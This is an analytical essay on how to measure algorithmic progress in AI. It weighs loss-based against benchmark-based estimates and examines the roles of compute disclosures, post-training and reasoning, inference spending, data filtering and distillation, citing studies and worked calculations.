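Anthropic had expected larger training runs. According to a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but future models would be much bigger. More than a year later, most new Claude models were still below 10²⁶ FLOP.

If compute at the frontier has grown more slowly than outsiders assumed, better methods and data must explain more of the improvement. In the Rosetta Stone study's estimate of 6 times a year, extra compute accounts for 0.25 of the leading models' yearly capability gain of 0.55. If compute had not grown at all, the same formula would give exp(0.55 ÷ 0.168), or about 26 times a year, which is as fast as many of the catch-up estimates.

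McCandlish's disclosure doesn't establish a rate like that, because it gives only an upper limit on training compute, not the compute of any particular model. A Claude model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a successor trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 would both be under the limit, but compute would have grown 4.5-fold, about as much as the Rosetta Stone calculation assumes.

"Most" also allows for exceptions among the most capable models. In a reply to backslashN, the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov argues that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov's compute figures are guesses, but this reading is consistent with what McCandlish said. Anthropic may also not be typical, since it believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data.

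The limit also applies to individual training runs, which are only part of what a developer spends on compute. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures on the same day and explained why compute has become a poor guide to capability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A model can therefore become cheaper to train while the research behind it becomes more expensive.

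## How much of the gap comes from post-training and longer reasoning?

Post-training and longer reasoning probably explain a large part of the gap between loss-based and benchmark-based estimates. Both can raise benchmark scores a lot without changing the reported loss, because developers measure loss on the base model, the model at the end of pretraining. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability scores at a fixed base-model loss have risen about half as fast as the scores of the leading models.

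### Why reasoning doesn't lower the loss

Reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts at a task, not better prediction of ordinary text. If a base model solves a type of math problem 5% of the time, training makes the successful approaches more common, and the finished model might solve it 60% of the time.

Long reasoning doesn't affect the loss either, because the model can't write anything before each prediction when its loss is measured. On a benchmark, a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, which lets it split a problem into steps, check the results and start again. OpenAI acknowledges that this kind of reasoning doesn't reduce perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

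Even an unchanged model can score much higher with more inference compute. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and a checker always recognises a correct answer, then

chance of success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 40% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeds 99% of the time. The actual gains are smaller because models tend to repeat their mistakes and checkers are imperfect, but the model's loss is the same regardless of the number of attempts.

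Post-training still depends on what the base model can do. Pachocki says most other methods harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* that Pachocki's post also links OpenAI's o-series reasoning models to the step-by-step reasoning that became effective with GPT-4's base model. Some post-training gains may therefore have needed an earlier fall in loss.

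### Early estimates of the gains

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated the size of such gains before the first reasoning models came out. They expressed each improvement, such as tool use, as the multiple of training compute that would have raised the score as much, and called this the compute-equivalent gain. Most of the improvements they surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20:

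| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on factual, mathematics and date questions | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Generating 100 solutions and submitting the one a verifier rates highest | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
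| Fine-tuning on cleaned technical text, then taking a majority vote among answers | Over 6 on two science and engineering benchmarks, over 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks | 10% | Over 16 times and over 64 times |
| Fine-tuning on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tasks | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Many of these figures are lower bounds, because Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running experiments. For example, Toolformer outperformed GPT-3, which they estimate took 20 times as much compute to train, so Toolformer's gain must be more than 20-fold. They don't have much confidence in any single estimate, but they think the overall pattern is informative.

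They also warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make a technique as useful as five times the training compute, because more training compute tends to help with almost everything. The InstructGPT row is an extreme case, because extra pretraining does little to make a model follow instructions.

One technique in the survey does improve text prediction. A model that retrieves passages similar to the text it is predicting had a gain of more than 43 on one next-word prediction dataset. Ho and colleagues excluded such models from their 2024 study, so the gain doesn't appear in the loss-based estimate.

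### Models with equal loss and different scores

The clearest recent evidence is in Kaplan's December 2026 post, which compares models that have nearly the same loss but very different scores on Anthropic's capability index. The losses and AECI scores below are from 机器之心's account of the post, and the last column adds Epoch AI's public index:

| Model | Base-model loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
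| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

The Claude losses aren't comparable with the OpenAI ones because each company uses its own text and units, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Comparisons within each company are still informative. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by only 0.002 while the AECI score rose by 22 points.

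GPT-4.5 shows that better pretraining helps too. It doesn't reason at length, but its loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and it scores 10 points higher on the AECI. It has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores below o1 and o3 on the AECI.

Most of the rise among the Claude models comes from 3.7 Sonnet, the only one with an extended reasoning mode. The smaller improvement from 3.5 to 3.6 suggests that other post-training changes also helped.

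Kaplan chose these examples to argue against using loss alone to limit AI development, so they aren't a random sample. Anthropic also tests Claude models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's models in their public ones. But the models rank in the same order on the public index, so the pattern isn't just caused by Anthropic's private benchmarks. Some base models with equal loss may also differ in ways that don't affect their loss on the test text, such as in their knowledge of mathematics, and this is harder to rule out.

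Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* calculates the compute-equivalent gain from GPT-4o to o1. Early reasoning models had a roughly 10-fold gain on graduate-level science questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

The Rosetta Stone study's slope implies a larger gain. Converting it to ECI points, using the positions of GPT-4 and GPT-5 on both scales, suggests that ten times the compute adds about 9 points. At that rate, o1's 14-point lead over GPT-4o is equivalent to nearly 40 times as much compute. Epoch AI's more direct estimate is probably better, because the slope comes from LLaMA models that don't reason at length. By either estimate, the improvement is equivalent to a compute increase of 10 times or more when measured by benchmarks, but to almost no increase when measured by loss.

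Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's base-model loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. That is a reasonable explanation of the rise in capability, but OpenAI's pretraining may also have become more efficient, reaching the same loss with less compute. The loss figures would not show that improvement unless OpenAI also published the compute.

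### Benchmark progress before and after reasoning models

Benchmark scores began rising faster around when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen 14 points a year since o1-mini and o1-preview came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several explanations of the trend by fitting each to earlier data and predicting later results. The best fit on three of the four measures was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest. Several curves that bend upwards also predicted well, so this doesn't establish that reasoning caused the whole acceleration. Developers also expanded reinforcement learning and inference compute over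 the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate.

The exception was WeirdML, where scores kept rising at a constant rate. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks on which models get only five attempts and no external tools. The measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

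The timing also differed between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread that continues into 2026, finds that progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. The thread suggests that each company sped up once, when it began using reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale. This would explain why the two accelerations look so similar, but there are few models before or after each one.

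### Progress at a fixed perplexity

Kaplan's examples don't show how much of the overall trend comes from sources other than lower loss. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) estimates this share for open-weight models. The sample contains 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It includes every reasoning model with an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for Ivanov's machine.

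Ivanov fitted the formula

ECI = a + b × log-perplexity of the base model + c × release date

The coefficient c estimates how much higher a model scores than one released a year earlier if their base models predict text equally well. It is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90).

For comparison, the highest score among open-weight reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year, with a 90% interval of 11.6 to 14.9. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

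The perplexity measurements are more comparable than the companies' own figures because Ivanov tested every base model on the same nine datasets, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and used only text from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The datasets cover web text, code and miscellaneous material, and any one of these groups alone gives nearly the same share. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that OpenAI's test on code could exaggerate recent progress, because newer models train more heavily on code. Ivanov's result suggests that the choice of text doesn't matter much, at least for this calculation.

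Other small changes to the method also made little difference. Larger ones, such as using models from only one developer, changed the estimate more, although the error bars included 52% every time. This is limited reassurance, because few of the 19 models in the sample come from any one developer.

The 52% is also an imprecise measure of post-training, because the date coefficient captures everything that changed over time without lowering perplexity, including longer reasoning, distillation from stronger models and training aimed at particular benchmarks. Newer base models also tend to have lower perplexity, which makes the effects of date and perplexity harder to separate. A high R² shows that the two together predict scores well, but it doesn't show that the regression estimates each one's share correctly.

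Other features of the design could make the estimated share too low. Every model in the sample already reasons at length, so the calculation leaves out the one-off jump that came with the first reasoning models. It also compares the average gain at fixed perplexity with the pace of the record-setting models, which may improve faster than the rest.

The earlier conversions give a rough idea of how much of the gap Ivanov's result could explain. If ten times the compute adds 14 points, as Epoch AI's estimate for o1 implies, then 6.9 points a year is equivalent to about three times as much compute each year. If it adds 9 points, the equivalent is about six times as much. Multiplying these factors by the loss-based rate of about 3 gives 9 to 18 times a year, which is close to many of the benchmark-based estimates. This assumes that the loss-based rate, which comes from models up to 2023, also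 applies to recent open-weight models.

Ivanov is unsure, with good reason, whether the 52% applies to closed models. Open-weight developers are mostly catching up with the leading closed ones, so they may find it cheaper to improve their models after pretraining. The largest closed developers may also divide their effort differently. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell unusually fast in 2026. That could have reduced the share of OpenAI's progress that came from other sources.

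The share could also change if developers agreed to limit perplexity. Ivanov calculates that such a limit would at most halve the speed of progress if the result carried over, but developers would then have a strong incentive to move resources into post-training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think it is plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

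### The compute that estimates leave out

The compute figures often leave out reinforcement learning and always leave out inference, so some of the apparent saving in training compute is compute that developers or users spent on those instead.

Omitting reinforcement learning matters more as developers spend more on it. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. It still scores 12 points higher on the ECI. An estimate based only on pretraining compute would exaggerate this efficiency gain. Counting all training compute would fix that but still leave out inference compute.

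A made-up example shows how inference compute can offset a saving in training. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter. Two models get the same benchmark score:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 30 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| Tokens per answer | 500 | 20,000 |
| Inference compute per answer (FLOP) | 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |

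Measured by training compute, efficiency has improved tenfold, but each answer takes 12 times as much compute. After about 8 billion answers, or eight for each of a billion users, this extra compute cancels out the saving in training.

Adding the benchmark's inference compute to the training compute wouldn't correct the estimate, because answering 1,000 questions takes the new model only 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a millionth of its training compute. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that inference compute matters little for whether someone could demonstrate a capability, but matters a lot when many people use it.

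Ord argues that reinforcement learning is closely connected to inference compute because it works mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs. The argument relies partly on OpenAI's charts of o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

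Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that the gains come largely from longer outputs, but questions the figure of 10,000. The charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. Better training methods since o1 have also probably made reinforcement learning more efficient, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

### Does reasoning count as algorithmic progress?

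There is still a good case for counting reasoning as algorithmic progress. An older model allowed to write 20,000 tokens wouldn't do nearly as well, since it would lose track of the problem or repeat its mistakes. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use those tokens productively. Epoch AI notes that this training also lets the model do some tasks it couldn't have done before with any amount of inference compute.

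Reasoning models often do better than their base models on mathematics and science even with extended reasoning turned off, so some of the improvement doesn't depend on longer answers. Epoch AI's analysis of the 10-fold gain suggests that about half of the benefit comes from the training itself. That half is an efficiency gain by almost any definition, provided that the training compute is counted.

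The inference cost of a given result also falls over time. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs fall 5-fold to 10-fold each year across tasks, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained on the outputs of larger ones.

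These arguments support counting the ability to reason as progress, but they don't justify ignoring the compute used to generate the extra tokens. If a new model matches an older one with a tenth of the training compute and the same inference compute, the efficiency gain is clearly tenfold. If it uses a tenth of the training compute but needs ten times the inference compute, whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many people use the model, and a single yearly factor doesn't show this.

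### How much came from spending more on inference?

The most direct estimate comes from Gundlach and colleagues in *The Price of Progress*. They used a regression to measure how fast benchmark scores rose, then repeated it with the price of running the benchmark held fixed. If the yearly gain is smaller in the second regression, some of the apparent progress coincided with higher spending.

They measured scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so that gains near 0% or 100% are comparable with gains in the middle. A rise of 0.7 roughly doubles that ratio.

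| Benchmark | Models included | Yearly gain | Yearly gain at a fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 53 data points, best value when released | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| GPQA Diamond | 138 data points, all models | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 7 data points, highest-scoring when released | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS Mock AIME) | 42 data points, best value when released | 2.60 | 2.20 |
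| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 13 data points, best value when released | 1.10 | 0.89 |

For the models that offered the best value, about half of the progress on science questions was associated with higher spending. The share was only 15% in mathematics and 19% in software engineering, although the software estimate is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have helped more on those two benchmarks without directly raising inference costs.

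For the highest-scoring models on GPQA Diamond, however, controlling for price made no difference to the rate of progress. This result rests on only seven data points, so it doesn't refute the larger analysis, but we would need better evidence before applying the claim that half of progress came from higher spending to the leading models.

Price is also an imperfect measure of inference compute, because markups vary and hardware gets cheaper each year. Some of the progress at a fixed price could therefore still come from using more compute.

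Inference costs can also rise because models do harder work, such as tasks that would take a person longer (Redwood Research, *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*). If a model moves from tasks that take a person one hour to tasks that take ten, and uses ten times as many tokens, its cost relative to a human worker hasn't changed. Redwood Research reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending a larger fraction of the human cost, and suspects that most progress in 2025 did not come from inference scaling in this sense.

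Ord is more concerned that costs are growing faster than the length of tasks that models can complete, in which case part of the apparent progress would come from rising spending. METR's data on task length gives some support to Redwood Research's view. Since 2024, task length has doubled about every three months even with spending limited to 1/32 of what a human would cost. Differences in the software used to run the models make the costs hard to compare, but if progress depended heavily on rising spending, such a tight limit should have slowed the trend.

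This defence doesn't apply to most of the benchmarks behind the estimates of algorithmic progress. The questions in GPQA Diamond are the same every year, so a model that uses ten times as many tokens on them is still doing the same task. For fixed benchmarks like this, estimates based only on training compute leave out the extra compute used to answer each question.

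## How much comes from better data and from distillation?

Better training data and distillation can both cut the training compute needed to reach a benchmark score without lowering loss by as much. They may also help explain why the faster estimates are so high. If efficiency had grown 10 times a year, it would have risen about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that better algorithms alone could have caused this, because the designs of the two models aren't that different.

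The evidence so far suggests that better public data explains only a modest part of the gap between loss-based and benchmark-based estimates. The effect of distillation is harder to estimate, because it depends on whether you count the compute that went into the larger model.

### Why loss can miss better data

Average loss weights every token of the test text equally, however useful it is to predict. Suppose a test text is 90% ordinary web pages and 10% mathematics, and a developer replaces some of the web pages in the training data with textbooks. Loss on the mathematics falls from 2.0 to 1.6, a large improvement, while loss on the web pages rises from 2.50 to 2.55. The average rises from 2.450 to 2.455, so by this measure the new data made the model slightly worse.

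Beren Millidge's essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that something like this has happened on a large scale. Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but does far better on benchmarks. Millidge attributes this mostly to training data that is closer to what people test, including much synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 learned mainly from ordinary web pages, so it is probably better than Qwen3 at predicting spam or obscure forum posts from 2008. Millidge admits that this is an impression from working in the field, without detailed evidence.

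There is also a mathematical reason to expect it. If a model learned its training text perfectly, its loss on a test text would be

loss = H(test) + KL(test ‖ training)

H is the unpredictability of the test text itself. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from having learned a different kind of text. Filtering the training data can't change H, so it lowers the loss of a perfect learner only if it makes the training text more like the test text. Real models are imperfect, and clean text can also help them by being easier to learn from.

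Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, used this formula to study a common kind of filter. A developer trains a classifier to tell ordinary web documents from a small set of trusted ones, then keeps only the web documents that score highest. They trained models with 350 million parameters on data from increasingly strict filters. As the filters became stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, generally rose, while loss on the trusted documents usually fell at first and then rose. With two of the trusted sets, the strictest filters led to a higher loss on those documents than no filtering.

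This happens because the classifier gives high scores to the kinds of documents that are common in the trusted set but rare on the web. When the researchers divided one trusted set into tenths by classifier score, loss on the highest-scoring tenth kept falling as the filter became stricter, while loss on the lowest-scoring tenth rose sharply. The highest-scoring documents were also the most similar to the benchmark. Measuring loss on "good" text instead of ordinary web text therefore doesn't solve the problem unless that text is similar to the benchmark.

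Deleting low-quality text can also raise benchmark accuracy while making perplexity worse. In *Text Quality-Based Pruning for Efficient Training of Language Models* (2024), average accuracy on 14 tasks peaked for most models after the researchers removed about 40% of a web collection or 20% of Wikipedia, but perplexity on held-out text got steadily worse as they removed more. *Gaperon* (2025) found that some filters also favour text that looks like benchmark questions.

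Some improvements in data do show up in loss, though. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on mixtures of web pages and synthetic text. It measured loss on WikiText-103 and 14 other kinds of English text, excluding code and mathematics. When a third of the training text was web pages rewritten by another model, models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets. Training only on synthetic textbooks gave a notably higher loss than training on web pages.

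A loss-based study would count the rewritten pages as a large gain in efficiency and the textbooks as a decline. The textbooks might still have helped on some benchmarks, but Kang and colleagues relied on loss and list benchmark tests as future work.

### Crossing old and new data with old and new models

Millidge suggested measuring how much of the progress comes from data by training old and new model designs on old and new datasets, with the same compute, and comparing the results. Patel and Han published a similar experiment in September 2026.

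For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public text collection and one public model recipe, meaning the architecture, optimiser, learning-rate schedule and similar choices. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections run from OpenWebText, which contains pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the whole web.

They trained combinations of the two at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the same tokenizer and context length throughout. At each budget, they varied model size and used held-out loss to find the best balance between parameters and data. They then scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

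To calculate an efficiency gain, they took the score that a 2019 baseline reached with a given budget and found the smallest budget at which the newer recipe or dataset matched it. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the gains were:

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 1.5 |
| Better model recipe | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Both, if the gains multiply | 44 | 1.9 |
| Both, measured together | About 15 | 1.57 |

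Data improvements were therefore worth about three times as much as model improvements. The two seemed mostly independent. Across all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. The other 12% includes interactions and noise, and each combination was trained only once.

Yet the measured gain from changing both was only a third of what multiplying the separate gains predicts. Gains that add in points would multiply in compute if every tenfold increase in compute added the same number of points for every combination, which needn't be true. Scale could matter too, since the 2025 combination matched the 2019 score with less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and some newer methods may do little in such small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a similar shortfall when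 several model components were changed at once.

Either way, Patel and Han's benchmark-based estimate of 1.57 times a year is well below the loss-based estimate of about 3. Using benchmarks therefore isn't enough to produce a fast rate, at least with easy questions, small base models and public data. Most of the extra progress in the much faster estimates must come from something this experiment left out, such as post-training, reasoning, distillation, private data, harder benchmarks or tracking only record-setting models.

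The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much of the gap better public data could explain. If loss missed the data gains completely and benchmarks captured them in full, benchmark-based rates would be about 1.5 times as high as loss-based ones. But Scher's lower figure of 16 times a year is nearly six times the loss-based figure of 2.8.

This estimate could be too low for other benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that include patents, scientific papers and code, did much worse in the experiment than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think little of this specialised material helps with English multiple-choice questions. On a coding benchmark, the ranking could easily reverse, and the measured gain from better data could be far larger. In Krajewski and colleagues' study, models trained only on web pages never did better than chance at coding.

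Loss and benchmarks also disagreed slightly within the experiment. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the GPT-NeoX recipe scored below the GPT-2 recipe on the benchmarks but had a lower loss on held-out educational web pages. This may just be noise in the benchmark scores.

The nanochat comparison from earlier is consistent with a large role for data, but it is weak evidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* breaks the 600-fold fall in cost since GPT-2 into factors of 8 for better data, 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms and 2.5 for other optimisations. The factor of 8 is close to Patel and Han's 12, but it is a guess that makes the four factors multiply to 600.

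### Does data quality matter less in larger models?

Patel and Han expect the balance between data and models to differ at the frontier. A small model has little room to store what it learns, so junk in the training data displaces useful information. A large model has spare capacity and may learn more from a huge, messy dataset than from a small, clean one. Very strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large training run would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works less well than using more varied text.

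They also think their method undervalues work on models. Much of that work makes large training runs possible, for example by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. These problems hardly arise in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the method doesn't measure the benefit of solving them.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) provide direct evidence on capacity in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter kept about half of the text and the strictest kept 2%. They trained models of different sizes on each version until further training stopped helping, and measured loss on three collections of cleaner text.

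With 15 million parameters, a model trained on the unfiltered sample did worse than models trained on all but the most strictly filtered version, and the gap showed no sign of closing. With 330 million parameters or more, training on the unfiltered sample eventually gave better results than training on any of the five filtered versions, and it did so sooner in larger models. Even documents with their words in random order eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model, perhaps because related words still appeared near each other.

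But the compute needed to make filtering unnecessary grows quickly with the size of the dataset. For a billion-parameter model, training on unfiltered text overtook training on text selected by one common filter after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten passes through 10 billion. Extrapolating to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training without filtering would become the best choice at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining runs they cite.

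Patel and Han are therefore probably right about the direction, but filtering should still save compute at the scale of today's largest models. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest sample was only 10 billion tokens.

The size of the datasets also works against their argument. OpenWebText, the 2019 dataset, has only about 9 billion tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs roughly 6 billion tokens, so OpenWebText is large enough. A run of 10²¹ FLOP needs about 58 billion, so a developer limited to OpenWebText would have to train on it about six times. Newer datasets are far larger, so the measured gain from data might grow with scale even if careful filtering matters less.

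### How distillation works

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only which token actually came next. In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns from the predictions of a larger or better one (the teacher). The teacher processes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training pushes the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the quantity that training reduces as

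student's distillation loss = −Σ p(a) ln q(a)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens a, p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. Ordinary training is the special case where p is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for all the others. After "The capital of France is", for example, ordinary training might reward only "Paris", while a teacher might give "Paris" 90% and spread the rest over words like "located" and "a". The student learns about all of these continuations from a single example.

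A developer without access to the teacher's probabilities can train the student on text that the teacher wrote. Alibaba combines both approaches in post-training its smaller models, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The student first trains on the teacher's answers to gain basic reasoning skills. In the second step, called on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each token closer to the teacher's. This lets the student learn from its own mistakes, which never appear in the teacher's answers.

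Synthetic pretraining data is a looser form of distillation. In Kang and colleagues' study, a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote web pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers, or wrote new textbook chapters from outlines. A new model then trained on this text. It benefited from the compute used to train the first model, even though it had no access to that model's probabilities.

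### Counting the teacher's compute

Estimates of a distilled model's training compute normally cover only the student model and leave out the teacher. Epoch AI notes that this understates the compute used to produce distilled models, and that studies of algorithmic progress then count the omitted compute as an efficiency gain.

Busbridge and colleagues separate the full cost into three parts. With the usual approximation for training and inference compute, it is

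total compute = 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T

N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The formula adds up the compute used to train the student, run the teacher on the student's training text, and train the teacher. Running the teacher takes more compute than training the student whenever the teacher has more than three times as many parameters. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) also finds that the teacher accounts for most of the compute, even when its training is excluded.

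The Apertus family of language models provides realistic numbers. According to *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026), a teacher with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, produced three students that each trained on 1.7 trillion tokens. The largest student has 4 billion parameters. The formula gives 4.1 × 10²² FLOP for training that student, 2.7 × 10²² for running the teacher on its text and 7.2 × 10²³ for training the teacher. (The compute figures in the paper are about half as large for teacher and students alike, so the ratios are nearly the same.)

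Now suppose that an older model with the same benchmark score had needed 4 × 10²³ FLOP without any teacher. This number is made up. The efficiency gain depends on how much of the teacher's compute you charge to the student:

| Teacher's compute charged to the student | Total (FLOP) | Apparent efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 × 10²² | 9.8 |
| Running the teacher, but not training it | 6.8 × 10²² | 5.9 |
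| All of it, shared equally among 100 students | 4.8 × 10²² | 8.3 |
| All of it, shared equally among three students | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 |
| All of it | 7.9 × 10²³ | 0.5 |

The same model looks either ten times as efficient as the old one or half as efficient. Sharing a teacher among several students makes a big difference because the developer trains the teacher once and can also reuse its recorded predictions, as the Apertus developers did for all three students.

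Epoch AI says that DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. That is a saving of more than thirtyfold if BERT's own training compute is left out. But DistilBERT could not be trained without BERT, and the two together took slightly more compute than BERT alone, for a slightly worse model.

This problem affects one of the comparisons behind the fast benchmark-based estimates. In Scher's check, Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B with an eleventh of the training compute, but it is one of six Qwen3 models that Alibaba distilled from larger ones. One of its possible teachers, Qwen3-235B-A22B, uses about 22 billion parameters for each token. If that teacher trained on 36 trillion tokens, like the smallest Qwen3 model, its training took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding the student's own 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP gives about 5.5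 × 10²⁴, compared with 8.6 × 10²⁴ for Qwen2.5-72B. Counting all of the teacher's training would therefore reduce the difference in compute from 11-fold to about 1.6-fold.

That would be too harsh, since the teacher is itself a product and also helped train other students. Alibaba also did this distillation after pretraining, and the two base models already performed about equally well. Most of the saving therefore probably came from other sources, possibly including better pretraining data.

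Writing synthetic data also takes compute, which can reduce the saving. The 7-billion-parameter model in Kang and colleagues' study performs about 14 billion operations for every token it reads or writes. If it reads one token for each token it writes, producing a rewritten token takes about 28 billion operations, while training a billion-parameter model on that token takes 6 billion. If a third of the training text is rewritten, the average compute per training token, including the rewriting, rises from 6 billion to about 15 billion operations. This reduces the saving from between 5-fold and 10-fold to between 2-fold and 4-fold.

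The correction is much smaller if the new model is large or if a developer uses the rewritten text to train many models. A bigger generator may also be unnecessary, since rewritten text from a model with 70 billion parameters was no better for training than text from one with 8 billion, and sometimes worse.

### How much compute distillation saves

Distillation doesn't save compute when the teacher is trained for only one student. Busbridge and colleagues tested students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When they included the compute used to train the teacher, the student always had a higher loss than a model of the same size trained in the ordinary way with the same total compute.

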